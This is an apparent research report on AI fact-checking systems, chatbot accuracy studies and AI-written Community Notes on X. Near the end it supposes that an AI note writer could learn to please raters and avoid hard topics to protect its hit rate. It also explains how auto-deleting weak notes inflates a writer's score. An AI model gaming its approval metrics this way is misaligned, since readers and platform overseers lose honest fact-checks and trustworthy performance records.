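A system can also have the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a system on the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the United States. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions, and the model correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but it then entered "supported" as its verdict. A safety rule required at least one supporting passage for that verdict. There was none, so the system changed the verdict to "not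 enough information".

Other claims failed in the same way. With the small collections, the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, even though the model had been given the complete evidence for 33 of them. Of those 33, the model itself declined to decide on 15, and the safety rules overturned its definite verdict on the other 18. The rules are meant to prevent definite verdicts that lack evidence, but they reduced accuracy on the AVeriTeC claims by six points, to 65%. Developers who see only the final score might pay for a better search engine when the fault lies in the model or the safety rules.

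### Writing the explanation

Professional fact-checkers publish an article with their verdict, and in 2026 the CheckThat! lab, an annual competition, added a task in which AI systems write this article. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes the task, in which each system receives a claim, a verdict and a set of documents. The organisers score how well the article matches the professionals' version, whether its citations are accurate and complete, and how much of the evidence it covers. Because the organisers supply the verdict, a high score doesn't show that a system can reach one itself.

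*SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (Hasan, Anik and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that includes an automatic audit. A model tests whether each sentence follows from the passage it cites, and the system then adds missing citations and removes unsupported ones. Commercial products could benefit from a similar audit. Researchers at WashU (2026) compared 98,020 claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, with the pages they cited. About 11% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by those pages, even though the cited sites had higher average credibility scores than the sites on the ordinary first page of results.

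Grok often gives readers no source to check. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found that only 30% of Grok's answers to verification requests named or linked to a source. About 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 10% gave only a verdict.

### How small errors add up

If each of the five steps is right 95% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, the whole process is right about 77% of the time (0.95<sup>5</sup>). To reach 95% overall, each step would have to be right about 99% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and that later steps never correct earlier errors. In practice, a system sometimes reaches the right verdict from the wrong evidence, which improves its score but can mislead people who rely on the explanation.

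If an AI system checks every post, most of its flags can be wrong even when it is usually right, because few posts are misleading. Suppose it checks 10,000 posts, of which 200 (2%) are misleading, and it correctly classifies 95% of the misleading posts and 95% of the sound ones. It flags 190 misleading posts, but also 490 of the 9,800 sound ones. Only 190 of its 680 flags, or about 28%, are correct.

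In general, if a share *b* of posts are misleading, and the checker flags a share *d* of those and a share *f* of the rest, the share of flags that are correct is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). Catching every misleading post would raise the 28% only to 29%, while cutting the false-alarm rate *f* from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 79%. Builders of always-on tools should therefore work on false alarms first.

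A second check on the flagged posts would also raise the figure, to 88% if its errors were independent of the first check's. That is a big assumption, since Grok and Perplexity come from different companies and both wrongly confirmed the story about the planes.

The problem nearly disappears when people choose what to check. Wack and Warren sampled 47,899 requests to Grok from early 2026. Of the posts Grok judged either true or false, it judged 49% false. If that share were accurate, about 95% of the same hypothetical checker's flags would be correct. A second AI system agreed with only 80–84% of a sample of Grok's verdicts, but the actual share of false posts is surely far above 2%. A tool that checks posts only on request can therefore be useful with much lower accuracy, although it cannot help people who never suspect a post is false.

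### How accurate the checkers are

In the AVeriTeC competition, a verdict counts only if the system also found good enough evidence for it. In 2025, when entrants could use only open models, the best entry scored 0.33 on 1,000 new claims and took 54 seconds per claim, according to *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025). The 2026 competition, which Cao and colleagues describe, allowed closed models and used 352 claims that combined text with images. The winner scored 0.55, and the organisers' basic system scored 0.11. The scores don't measure progress between the two years, because the claims, the permitted models and the scoring all differed.

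The 2026 entrants did worst when the right answer was that the evidence was missing or contradictory. The winner scored zero on claims without enough evidence and 0.29 on claims with conflicting evidence, though the test had only about 21 of the first kind and 7 of the second. About 78% of the test claims were false, so a system that called everything false would get most of the verdicts right. The evidence requirement guards against this, but the automatic scoring of evidence is weak. Its ratings of how fully a system had covered the evidence correlated at only 0.31 with human ratings, while human raters correlated at 0.50 with each other. The entrants used models from 2025, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, so today's best systems may do better.

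*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested 15 models on thousands of claims that the American site PolitiFact had already rated. Each model had to choose among six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire" (Stanford, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*). Web search helped moderately, and summaries of PolitiFact's articles helped far more. A model that has the relevant summary is mostly looking up a journalist's answer, so this method is useful for repeated claims but helps little with new ones.

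Other studies test AI assistants on ordinary questions about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. In the BBC's own results, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37%. The EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

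In the Stanford HAI study, researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions in February 2026 about BBC reporting from the same day. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Most answers were accurate, but a chatbot could answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next.

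TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* describes one of those mistakes. Full Fact asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. Gemini subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total through 1 August, 14,526, and got 12,210. The subtraction was correct, but the result included people who arrived on 1 August. Gemini didn't need to calculate the number, because an official figure was available.

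### Asking Grok whether a post is true

The heaviest known use of AI for checking claims is on X, where anyone can reply to a post and ask Grok whether it is true. Indicator reports that this question was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the platform. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Most requests concerned politics, economics and current events. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity.

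People ask Grok to check claims partly because it is fast. Wack and Warren found that it usually replied in about a minute. Only 3.3% of the posts that people asked about had a displayed Community Note, and the typical note appeared more than seven hours after the first question to Grok. *Asking Grok* (2026) also finds little overlap between the posts that people ask Grok about and those with notes.

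To measure accuracy, Renault and colleagues had professional fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64% of the time. A later version of the study, which Wack and Warren cite, used 188 posts and found that Grok agreed with a fact-checker almost as often (57.9%) as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). Because the fact-checkers often disagreed with each other, Grok's 42% rate of disagreement with them is not a measure of how often it was wrong.

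It also doesn't mean that Grok can replace professional fact-checkers. The two bots agreed on only 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and on 13.6% one rated the post true and the other rated it false. Professionals can also take a day to make a phone call or find the original file, whereas Grok's reply is final after a minute.

### Why the results differ

Chatbots can get 95% of news questions right in one study, while another finds significant problems in 45% of their answers. The results differ partly because the studies count different things. A correct answer with a bad link passes a multiple-choice test but can fail a journalist's review. Multiple-choice questions are also easier. When the Stanford HAI researchers let chatbots answer freely, accuracy fell by 16–17%.

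The wording of a question can matter even more. The same researchers added one false detail to each question in a set. Four leading models that had scored 88–96% under normal conditions then scored between 70% (Grok 4) and 19% (GPT-5). Some models noticed the false detail but still chose the wrong answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. People who ask a chatbot about a rumour often word the question as if the rumour were true, so the lower scores may be closer to the accuracy they get.

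NewsGuard tests this kind of case by asking chatbots about false claims in circulation. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that in January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated such claims more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported a rate of 35% for August 2025, up from 18% a year before. The January test used only ten claims, so one difficult rumour can change the result noticeably. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that the first page of search results failed to challenge false stories more often than chatbots did.

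Breaking news is harder to check than old news because the evidence may not exist yet, but other recent claims are not necessarily harder. In the 2026 image competition, most teams did better on claims from after January 2025 than on older ones, perhaps because newer web pages are easier to find, though there were only 22 recent claims.

War footage combines breaking news with images. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes large amounts of recycled video and AI-generated depictions of strikes in June 2025. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that manipulated content spread much further in the 2026 Middle East war than in earlier conflicts. A model may describe the flames in a video perfectly but fail to identify where it was filmed. Full Fact found that Grok had identified a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv. Indicator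 advises against relying on Grok for a single verdict on conflict images or fast-moving news, but thinks its verdicts may be right more often than wrong across many posts.

### Flagging misleading rhetoric

Some sentences mislead without containing a false claim. Forethought's sketch of a rhetoric highlighter extends the pipeline to these. Suppose an article says, "Even the government's own scientists admit that the vaccine programme is collapsing", and cites a report on delivery delays. The tool would work as follows:

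1. Separate what the sentence states from what it implies. Here it implies that the scientists had been hiding something.
2. Fetch the relevant passages of the cited report.
3. Run classifiers for different faults, such as loaded wording, selective quotation or a misused citation.
4. Estimate how much each fault would mislead a reader.
5. Show only the flags that are serious, clear and not repetitive.

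A misrepresented citation is the easiest fault to establish, because the tool can compare the article with the report it cites. If the report mentions late deliveries in two regions and the article says "collapsing", the article misrepresents it. Loaded wording is harder to establish because there is no equivalent source to check it against, and an emotional word such as "massacre" is sometimes accurate.

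False alarms would be frequent. If someone reads 600 sentences in an hour, 2% of them are misleading, and the highlighter is right 95% of the time, the reader will see about 11 correct flags and 29 wrong ones, or a wrong one every two minutes. Forethought suggests starting with a tool for writers, which would spare readers some of these false alarms because a writer could dismiss a wrong flag once for everyone. But a propagandist could use the same tool to revise a text until no flags remained. Omissions of inconvenient facts would probably survive this editing most often, because the tool would have no sentence to highlight.

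### Scoring a public figure's record

Reliability tracking applies the pipeline to a person's past statements. Forethought's version would collect the statements, take a sample with dates, and sort the sample into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would check factual claims against primary sources, predictions against what happened, and promises against what the person did. Each type would get its own score, since someone who is reliable about the past may still predict poorly.

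A checker's errors matter less when it scores many statements by one person than when it labels single posts. If it is right 95% of the time on both true and false statements, someone who makes true statements a proportion *p* of the time gets an average score of 0.05 + 0.9*p*. Anyone who knows the error rate can therefore work out that a score of 0.86 means about 90% of the statements were true. This correction fails if the checker makes more mistakes about one party than another. The sample also has to be large. At a true rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 points either way with 100 statements and about 2.5 with 1,000.

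An AI system has to interpret a vague statement before scoring it. Forethought would score "crime is down" by averaging over the plausible readings. If there is a 60% chance that the speaker meant all recorded crime, which fell, and a 40% chance that she meant violent crime, which rose, she scores 0.6. That seems fair for one remark, but it gives politicians a reason to be vague, because a statement with at least one true reading never scores zero. The probabilities are also a matter of judgement, and the speaker's opponents would choose different ones.

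One of Forethought's options for disputed subjects is to let users name the sources they trust. Two voters could then see different scores for the same politician, each correct according to that voter's sources. Leaving out disputed claims would give everyone the same score, but those claims may be the politician's most important statements.

People would also adapt to the score. They could make only safe, boring statements, or delete those that turned out to be wrong. Forethought would also record who says interesting things and who deletes posts. A tracker that archives statements early can at least keep deleted statements in the sample.

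A politician's record compiled from existing fact-checks would depend mainly on how fact-checkers chose the claims, and they mostly choose ones that look wrong. Wack and Warren calculate that only 8% of the verdicts from 39 organisations were "true". One exception, Wisconsin Watch, answers questions from readers, and 74% of its verdicts were "true". A random sample of the politician's statements would avoid this problem, but many of them would be trivial, so the tracker would also need a rule for which ones matter.

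### Tracing a claim to its source

A provenance tracer would break a document into claims, mark which are original and which come from elsewhere, and trace the borrowed claims back through a tree of citations. Where an author gives no citation, it would estimate the source. It would then rate each link and look for conflicts of interest and circular citations. Public databases would store the results so that nobody had to trace a popular claim twice.

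Tracing articles back to their sources can change how strong the evidence looks. Suppose ten articles report that a new battery lasts 20 years. Six cite a news agency, three cite one of those six, and one cites the manufacturer. If the agency's story relies on the manufacturer's press release, all ten articles depend on a single source with a financial interest in the claim. A checker that only counted articles would mistake them for ten independent sources.

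Errors also accumulate in long chains, a risk Forethought mentions. If the system identifies each link correctly 95% of the time, it reaches the true origin of a five-link chain about 77% of the time. However, a reader can inspect a link and reject a bad one, which is harder with a verdict alone. For pictures and video, tracing means finding earlier copies, usually by reverse image search. Fact-checkers used it for 67% of the test claims in the 2026 image competition. Cao and colleagues recommend using several search engines, since a single one may find nothing.

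AI-written text can break the chain of sources behind a claim. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search tools in 2025 and found all of them bad at citing news. Forethought would treat an AI answer without sources as weak evidence, which would give companies a reason to provide them. It would also give forgers a reason to create respectable-looking documents to cite for their claims. A tool would then trace such a claim correctly to a worthless source, so it also has to judge whether the source is reliable.

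### What checking costs

Forethought's estimate of $0.01 to $0.10 per post assumes that a model writes about 1,000 tokens, which implies a price of $10 to $100 per million tokens. Its lowest figure for an hour of rhetoric highlighting, $1 for 3 million tokens, implies about $0.33 per million, so the two estimates assume very different models. Because prices vary so much and change often, the table applies the same three round, illustrative prices to every task.

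| Price per million tokens | One post, from memory (1,000 tokens) | One post, with evidence (5,000 tokens) | One hour of reading (3 million tokens) | Record of 1,000 statements (5 million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $0.0005 | $0.0025 | $1.50 | $2.50 |
| $5 | $0.005 | $0.025 | $15 | $25 |
| $25 | $0.025 | $0.125 | $75 | $125 |

The column with evidence adds 4,000 tokens for the model to read, roughly the most that Pavlíček and colleagues' system passes to its judging model. The column excludes search fees, and repeated searching multiplies the cost. In their tests with small collections, repeated searching took two to nine times as many model calls and did not consistently improve accuracy.

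A builder can save money by screening everything with a cheap model and using an expensive one only on what the cheap one flags. If the 50-cent model reads the full hour's text and passes 5% of the work to the $25 model, the cost falls from $75 to $5.25. But the expensive model never checks what the cheap one misses. Running the expensive model on everything avoids this problem, and if 10,000 readers of the same articles split the $75, each pays less than a cent.

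## AI-written Community Notes on X

Volunteers write and rate Community Notes on X, and one note can inform everyone who sees a post. AI systems have also written notes since September 2025, and by June 2026 they wrote more than half of the notes X displayed. People still do all the rating, so the programme tests whether readers who disagree about politics will accept fact-checks written by AI.

### How ratings decide which notes appear

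Raters mark a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The bridging algorithm, as *Community Notes by X* explains, treats each rating as the sum of four terms:

predicted rating = general average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm works out raters' viewpoints from past patterns of agreement, without asking about their politics. According to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), negative viewpoint values mostly belong to left-leaning raters and positive values to right-leaning ones.

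Suppose the general average is 0.5, everyone is equally lenient, and viewpoints are −1 for left-leaning raters and +1 for right-leaning raters. If every left-leaning rater gives a note 1 and every right-leaning rater gives it 0, the model fits these ratings exactly when the note has a viewpoint of −0.5 and a helpfulness of 0, because 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 and 0.5 + 0 + (1 × −0.5) = 0. If both sides give a note 1, the model fits exactly only if the note has a viewpoint of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.5.

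A note that only one political side finds helpful doesn't get a higher helpfulness score when more of its raters come from that side. If 80 of a note's 100 raters lean left and only those 80 find it helpful, its score is still 0.

X displays a note when its score passes a threshold, which was 0.40 in the version of the algorithm Twitter's team published in 2022. The rules have since become more complicated. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a June 2026 study by the think tank R Street, describes a rule that holds back notes with sharply one-sided support, even when most raters liked them.

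A note also needs enough ratings, because the algorithm pulls every score towards zero and only more ratings can overcome this. If the pull is as strong as 2.5 ratings (an invented figure), a note that *n* raters from both sides all find helpful scores 0.5 × *n*/(*n* + 2.5). That is 0.33 after five ratings, 0.40 after ten and 0.47 after 40. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the real system a note generally needs at least ten ratings to become Rated Helpful (in full, Currently Rated Helpful), the status at which everyone sees it. It can become Rated Not Helpful after about five. All other notes have the status Needs More Ratings, and most never leave it.

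X publishes the algorithm, the notes and the ratings. The similar systems at Meta, TikTok and YouTube are closed (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Community Notes*), so nearly all the evidence comes from X.

### What a displayed note does to a post

Notes reduce the spread of misleading posts. Miller and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Slaughter and others in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. They also cite work by Chuai and others, who found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

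However, most views of a post come in the first few hours, and ISD (2025), a research group that studies disinformation, found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a displayed note. If 80% of a post's reposts happen before the note appears, and the note prevents 46% of the rest, total reposts fall by only 9%. If half happen before the note appears, the total falls by 23%.

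More writers and faster writing should therefore help, as long as the raters keep up.

### How AI writers join

X announced on 1 July 2025 that it would let bots write Community Notes. BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts* quotes the company as saying that bots would have to "earn the ability to write notes". They could also lose that ability. X accepted the first AI writer on 2 September. Anyone can apply with an X account that has a verified phone number and email address and is not already a contributor. Under X's developer guide, a note can have up to 280 characters and must link to a source. Raters see a label saying that AI wrote the note.

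An applicant first writes trial notes, and X runs three tests on the latest 50:

- At least 95% of the notes must have links that work.
- At least 98% must pass a classifier that looks for harassment and abuse.
- The notes must score well enough on ClaimOpinion, a small model that learned from past ratings to predict whether a note deals with the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% must score above the weakest fifth of displayed notes, and no more than 30% may score below the weakest twentieth.

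None of the tests checks whether a note is true, and few applicants fail them. Of the 65 accounts that Miller and colleagues counted, five failed on ClaimOpinion, 13 never finished 50 trial notes, and 15 passed but published nothing. The other 32 published notes, and 19 of those were still active.

The stricter control is a daily limit that depends on the writer's hit rate:

hit rate = (*H* − *N*) / (*H* + *N* + *M*)

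Here *H* is the number of recent notes that are Rated Helpful, *N* the number that are Rated Not Helpful and *M* the number still waiting for more ratings. The two-week version of the calculation leaves out notes with no verdict and fewer than ten ratings, so it doesn't penalise writers for choosing posts that few people saw.

A writer with 20 helpful notes, 5 unhelpful ones and 75 undecided has a hit rate of 15%, which allows 200 notes a day. A rate of 10% allows 50, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. New writers must build up to these limits. The limit drops at once to five a day if raters rejected three of the writer's last five notes that got a verdict, and to two if they rejected eight of the last ten.

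This formula doesn't apply to human writers, and most would do badly under it. Of their notes with a verdict or at least ten ratings, 10.4% are Rated Helpful and 9.0% are Rated Not Helpful. The difference is a hit rate of 1.4%, which would give an AI writer the minimum limit of five notes a day.

AI writers can only choose posts from four feeds, which X fills with posts that users have flagged by formally requesting a note or by asking Grok whether the post is true. A post usually enters the largest feed first and moves into smaller ones as more people ask about it.

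| Feed | Posts per day | Median age of a post | Share of posts with a displayed human note that the feed contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24.3% |
| Large | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 52.5% |
| XL | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70.3% |
| XXL | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73.4% |

The smallest feed is open to every writer. The others require at least 100 notes, a hit rate of 5% or more, and a rejection rate of no more than 10%. The largest also requires a writer's helpful notes to outnumber its unhelpful ones by at least 100 over the past 90 days. As a result, inexperienced writers mostly see posts that are ten hours old, while those with the best records can start much earlier.

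### X's own writer, step by step

The largest AI writer is X's own. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, and they built the Community Writer, which follows the same tests, limits and feeds as everyone else's bots. They have made the code public. It works in six steps:

1. **Choosing posts.** A small neural network estimates the chance that each post will end up with a displayed note. It uses the text, the author's following and history of notes, and how quickly people are viewing and sharing the post. In the largest feed it discards 83% of posts, partly because a post that few people see will never attract ten raters.
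2. **Ordering them.** The writer starts with posts from the smallest feed and those with the best scores, and takes the newest first.
3. **Drafting.** Two language models research each post on the web and on X, including its images and video. One is Grok 4.20. The other, CN Grok, had extra training on Community Notes data to produce notes that people find helpful, and it also receives the sources that users suggested in their requests. Either model can decline to write. Each produces up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion selects the best from each model.
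4. **Rejecting drafts.** One filter predicts whether raters will approve the note, and it is stricter when fewer users have asked for one. Another compares the draft with the writer's latest 100 successful notes and latest 100 failures. A third compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. If the note says a photo is old, a cited page has to contain exactly that photo.
5. **Trying again.** For some very new posts, the writer makes another attempt after 45 minutes. It also reconsiders published notes that have not succeeded after one hour and three hours, and publishes a revision only if it differs enough from the original.
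6. **Deleting weak notes.** Every minute, the software collects the latest ratings and estimates whether each note can still succeed. It removes those that probably can't, sometimes after only three ratings.

Very few posts end up with a note that X displays. Over four weeks in June 2026, the largest feed supplied 682,889 posts. The writer kept about 117,000 of them, drafted notes for about 77,000 and published notes on 8,981. X displayed notes on 946.

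Most of these filters predict whether raters will like a note. The screenshot comparison and the models' own research are the main steps where evidence can stop a false note.

Deleting a note spares raters some work and also improves the writer's record. A deleted note still counts in the denominator of the hit rate, but raters can no longer reject it, so nothing is subtracted from the numerator. If the writer in the earlier example deleted its five unpopular notes before raters rejected them, it would have the same number of helpful notes, but its hit rate would rise from 15% to 20% and its daily limit from 200 to 500.

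### Do raters prefer notes by AI?

Like Miller and colleagues, Li and Bakker evaluated their own system, an AI writer that they ran on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They had earlier written a paper with members of X's team. Their software used Grok 4 Fast to search and GPT-5 mini to decide whether a note was needed and to write it. It produced no note about 36% of the time. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. In total, 42,521 raters gave these notes 108,169 ratings.

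X displayed 13.1% of the AI's notes and 18.0% of the human ones, but the AI was at a disadvantage because it could not write a note until enough users had flagged the post. On the 814 posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The typical human note ended up with 51 ratings and the typical AI note with 22. The scoring system pulls a note's score closer to zero when it has fewer ratings, so it held the AI's scores down more.

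Li and Bakker adjusted for this in several ways. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X displayed 27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human notes. Among notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, it displayed 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human notes, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with only 405 notes. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18 for the human notes.

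The AI's advantage is clearer in the individual ratings, but it varies with the raters' politics. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters rated its notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters rated them only about 0.01 higher. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, the AI note was rated higher in 15.8%, and the human note was rated higher in 13.2%. With equal exposure, this AI writer was about as likely as a person to get a note displayed, and raters liked its notes a little more.

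R Street found a much larger advantage for AI notes. It compared 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts with 392,451 human notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and found that X displayed AI notes at twice the rate of human notes. R Street does not run an AI writer, but it uses the results to argue against European-style regulation of platforms.

| Comparison | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
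|---|---|---|
| R Street, all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| R Street, only notes that reached a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Li and Bakker, all notes on the posts their AI chose | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker, notes within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

The studies conflict mostly because the human rate is 8.9% in R Street's and 18.0% in Li and Bakker's. R Street counted human notes on all posts, including many warnings about cryptocurrency scams. Li and Bakker counted only human notes on posts that many users had already flagged, where raters are easier to find. AI writers always work on flagged posts, so R Street's comparison gives them an advantage unrelated to how well they write.

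The figures of 88.8% and 68.5% also call for caution because they cover only the notes that reached a verdict, which were 20% of the AI notes and 13% of the human ones. R Street uses them to project that about 6,200 of 7,040 neglected AI notes would be displayed if people rated them, which assumes the neglected notes are as good as the others. Miller and colleagues point out that contributors are free to skip notes they don't find helpful, so some of the neglected notes may have been skipped for that reason.

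According to X's figures for June 2026, its own Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, and its notes received 22% of the ratings. Its notes were about 1.6 times as likely to be displayed as notes from anyone else, and it needed about a quarter as many ratings per displayed note. Deletion accounts for some of the saving, because a note deleted after three ratings, for example, doesn't go on to collect 50.

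Miller and colleagues also compared Community Writer with X's "top writers", the 3.5% of active human writers with the best records. Of the ratings given to Community Writer's notes, 29% went to notes that X eventually displayed, compared with 17% for top writers' notes. They did not adjust for differences between the posts that people and AI write about, so this is better evidence of efficiency than of skill.

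### Notes that people and AI revise together

In February 2026 X began to combine human and AI writing in collaborative notes. When a top writer flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok may then produce a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions produced up to 5 May, on 10,600 posts.

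The feedback improved the notes. Final versions scored higher than first drafts, and notes with seven or more versions improved most. Grok adopted 38% of suggestions that criticised a source but only about 1% of those that expressed a personal value judgement. Nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing checkable.

Even so, only 1.8% of collaborative notes became Rated Helpful, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes from the same months. Part of the gap arises because X counts every version as a separate note, so a post with five versions and one success adds four failures. But if the 1.8% refers to versions, about 345 succeeded, so even counted by post, the success rate was at most 3.3%.

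The larger problem is a lack of raters. The median collaborative note had five raters, even counting everyone who rated any version, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human notes. Each new version also starts with no ratings, and only 41% of those who rated the first version came back to rate the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying some of the earlier ratings forward. That seems worth trying, because 76.5% of the posts with collaborative notes had no other note.

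### A few writers, and not enough raters

Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes X displayed in the first three weeks of May 2026. X's own company probably wrote many of them, because its Community Writer runs on several accounts and produced 52% of displayed notes the following month. Indicator, however, described the people behind such accounts as a small group of hobbyists and researchers.

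This matters because the designers of Community Notes wanted to keep the company out of decisions about individual notes. X says raters still make those decisions. Keith Coleman, the executive in charge of the programme, told Indicator that people clearly value the AI notes. Anyone can also inspect the Community Writer's code, and if it began to favour one party, raters from the other could block its notes.

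Raters can only approve notes that have been proposed, so if a dominant writer ignored a subject or a language, the ratings wouldn't reveal the gap. Indicator found that the bots' topics and languages reflect how their operators set them up. Human writers fill some of the gaps. In June, 30% of the posts with a displayed note had no proposal from any AI.

The shortage of raters is harder to solve, because AI can produce notes much faster than volunteers can read them. Over half of the notes with the status "Needs More Ratings" have fewer than ten ratings, so they have almost no chance of appearing. Many AI notes also waste raters' time. In Li and Bakker's test, raters who criticized a note said it was not needed 37% of the time for AI notes and 26% of the time for human ones. R Street gives the example of a note that correctly identified where a meme character came from, even though the post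 was a joke. R Street estimates that raters spent 6,900 hours over seven months on AI notes they considered unnecessary.

R Street proposes showing raters notes by writers with good records first, and adding AI raters whose votes would count for less. Changing the order would have few drawbacks, though it would make it harder for new writers to build a record. AI raters are riskier because they might make the same mistakes as AI writers that run on similar models, and human agreement is the system's main protection against such mistakes.

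### Approval and accuracy

All of these studies measure success by whether raters approved the notes. None had fact-checkers test a sample of displayed AI notes against the evidence, so it is still unclear how many are true. The best accuracy figure covers only older notes written by people about COVID-19 vaccines. Allen and others, cited by Miller and colleagues, found that 97% of the notes they examined were entirely accurate.

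Raters catch some errors. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) found AI-written notes that did not reflect Donald Trump's return to the presidency, and raters kept them from appearing. But CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) also describes an unapproved draft that did damage. An AI writer wrongly dated a television clip of an October 2025 protest in Boston to 2017. Only contributors could see the note, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. The bot eventually corrected the error.

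People can also vote down notes that are accurate. In an article on Community Notes contributors, CJR describes a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy that received a helpful note within about three hours. The account that had posted the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful. About a day later, the note had lost its helpful status. CJR found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and one other.

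Li and Bakker provide some indirect evidence that AI notes are reliable. Among cited websites with an independent rating, the AI's sources scored 3.48 out of 5 for factual reporting and the human writers' sources scored 3.21. The difference is modest, and a note can misdescribe a good source.

An AI writer that learns from raters' approval may learn to please them instead of informing readers. The bridging algorithm limits this, since pleasing only one side gains the writer nothing, but it also rewards avoiding controversial subjects. Suppose a true note about a fake shark photo has a 30% chance of appearing and a true note about an election rumour has a 5% chance. A writer that needs 20% of its notes to appear will choose the shark photo, even if the rumour does more harm. According to ISD, the whole programme has a related problem, because displaying more notes on controversial subjects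 might reduce people's trust in it.

The evidence so far does not show that AI writers avoid politics. R Street found that X displayed 15.8% of AI-written political notes and only 5.7% of human-written ones. Neutral wording could explain the difference, since raters complain less about bias in AI notes. The AI writers could also be choosing easier political posts, and R Street's data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A fair test would give AI and human writers the same random sample of misleading posts and have fact-checkers judge every note, including those that raters never approved.

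Professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) said that community notes could cover far more claims than professionals can, but criticised the notes' uneven quality, slow publication and risk of bias.

### Whether people will keep writing

If AI writers reach most posts first, volunteers may stop writing notes. Researchers know little about what motivates them. As *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) observes, volunteers work unpaid for a private company, and only about one note in ten appears publicly. In De and colleagues' data, 4.8% of contributors' suggestions on collaborative notes objected to any use of AI.

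People had not stopped writing Community Notes by early 2026. R Street counted between 54,000 and 70,000 human notes a month with no clear decline, but AI wrote at most 13% of notes in any of those months. X's figures for June imply that everyone other than the Community Writer proposed very roughly 58,000 notes in four weeks. This total includes other bots, so human writing may have fallen a little but had not collapsed.

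Miller and colleagues report that X displayed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before the first AI writer joined. If the Community Writer still wrote 52% of displayed notes, as it did in June, the number from everyone else had fallen by about 11%. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different months, but it suggests that AI notes have partly replaced human ones as well as adding to them.

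Miller and colleagues see it more positively. In June, 42% of the posts with a displayed note had only AI proposals. They take this to mean that people saw the AI's note, found it helpful and felt no need to write another. But some people may have given up competing with software that can publish within minutes. Losing those writers would matter most for fast-moving events and subjects that require local knowledge, where Miller and colleagues say human notes often do best. It could also reduce the supply of raters, since X's most active writers and raters are often the same people, and AI notes can't appear without raters.

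## How AI systems forecast, and how well

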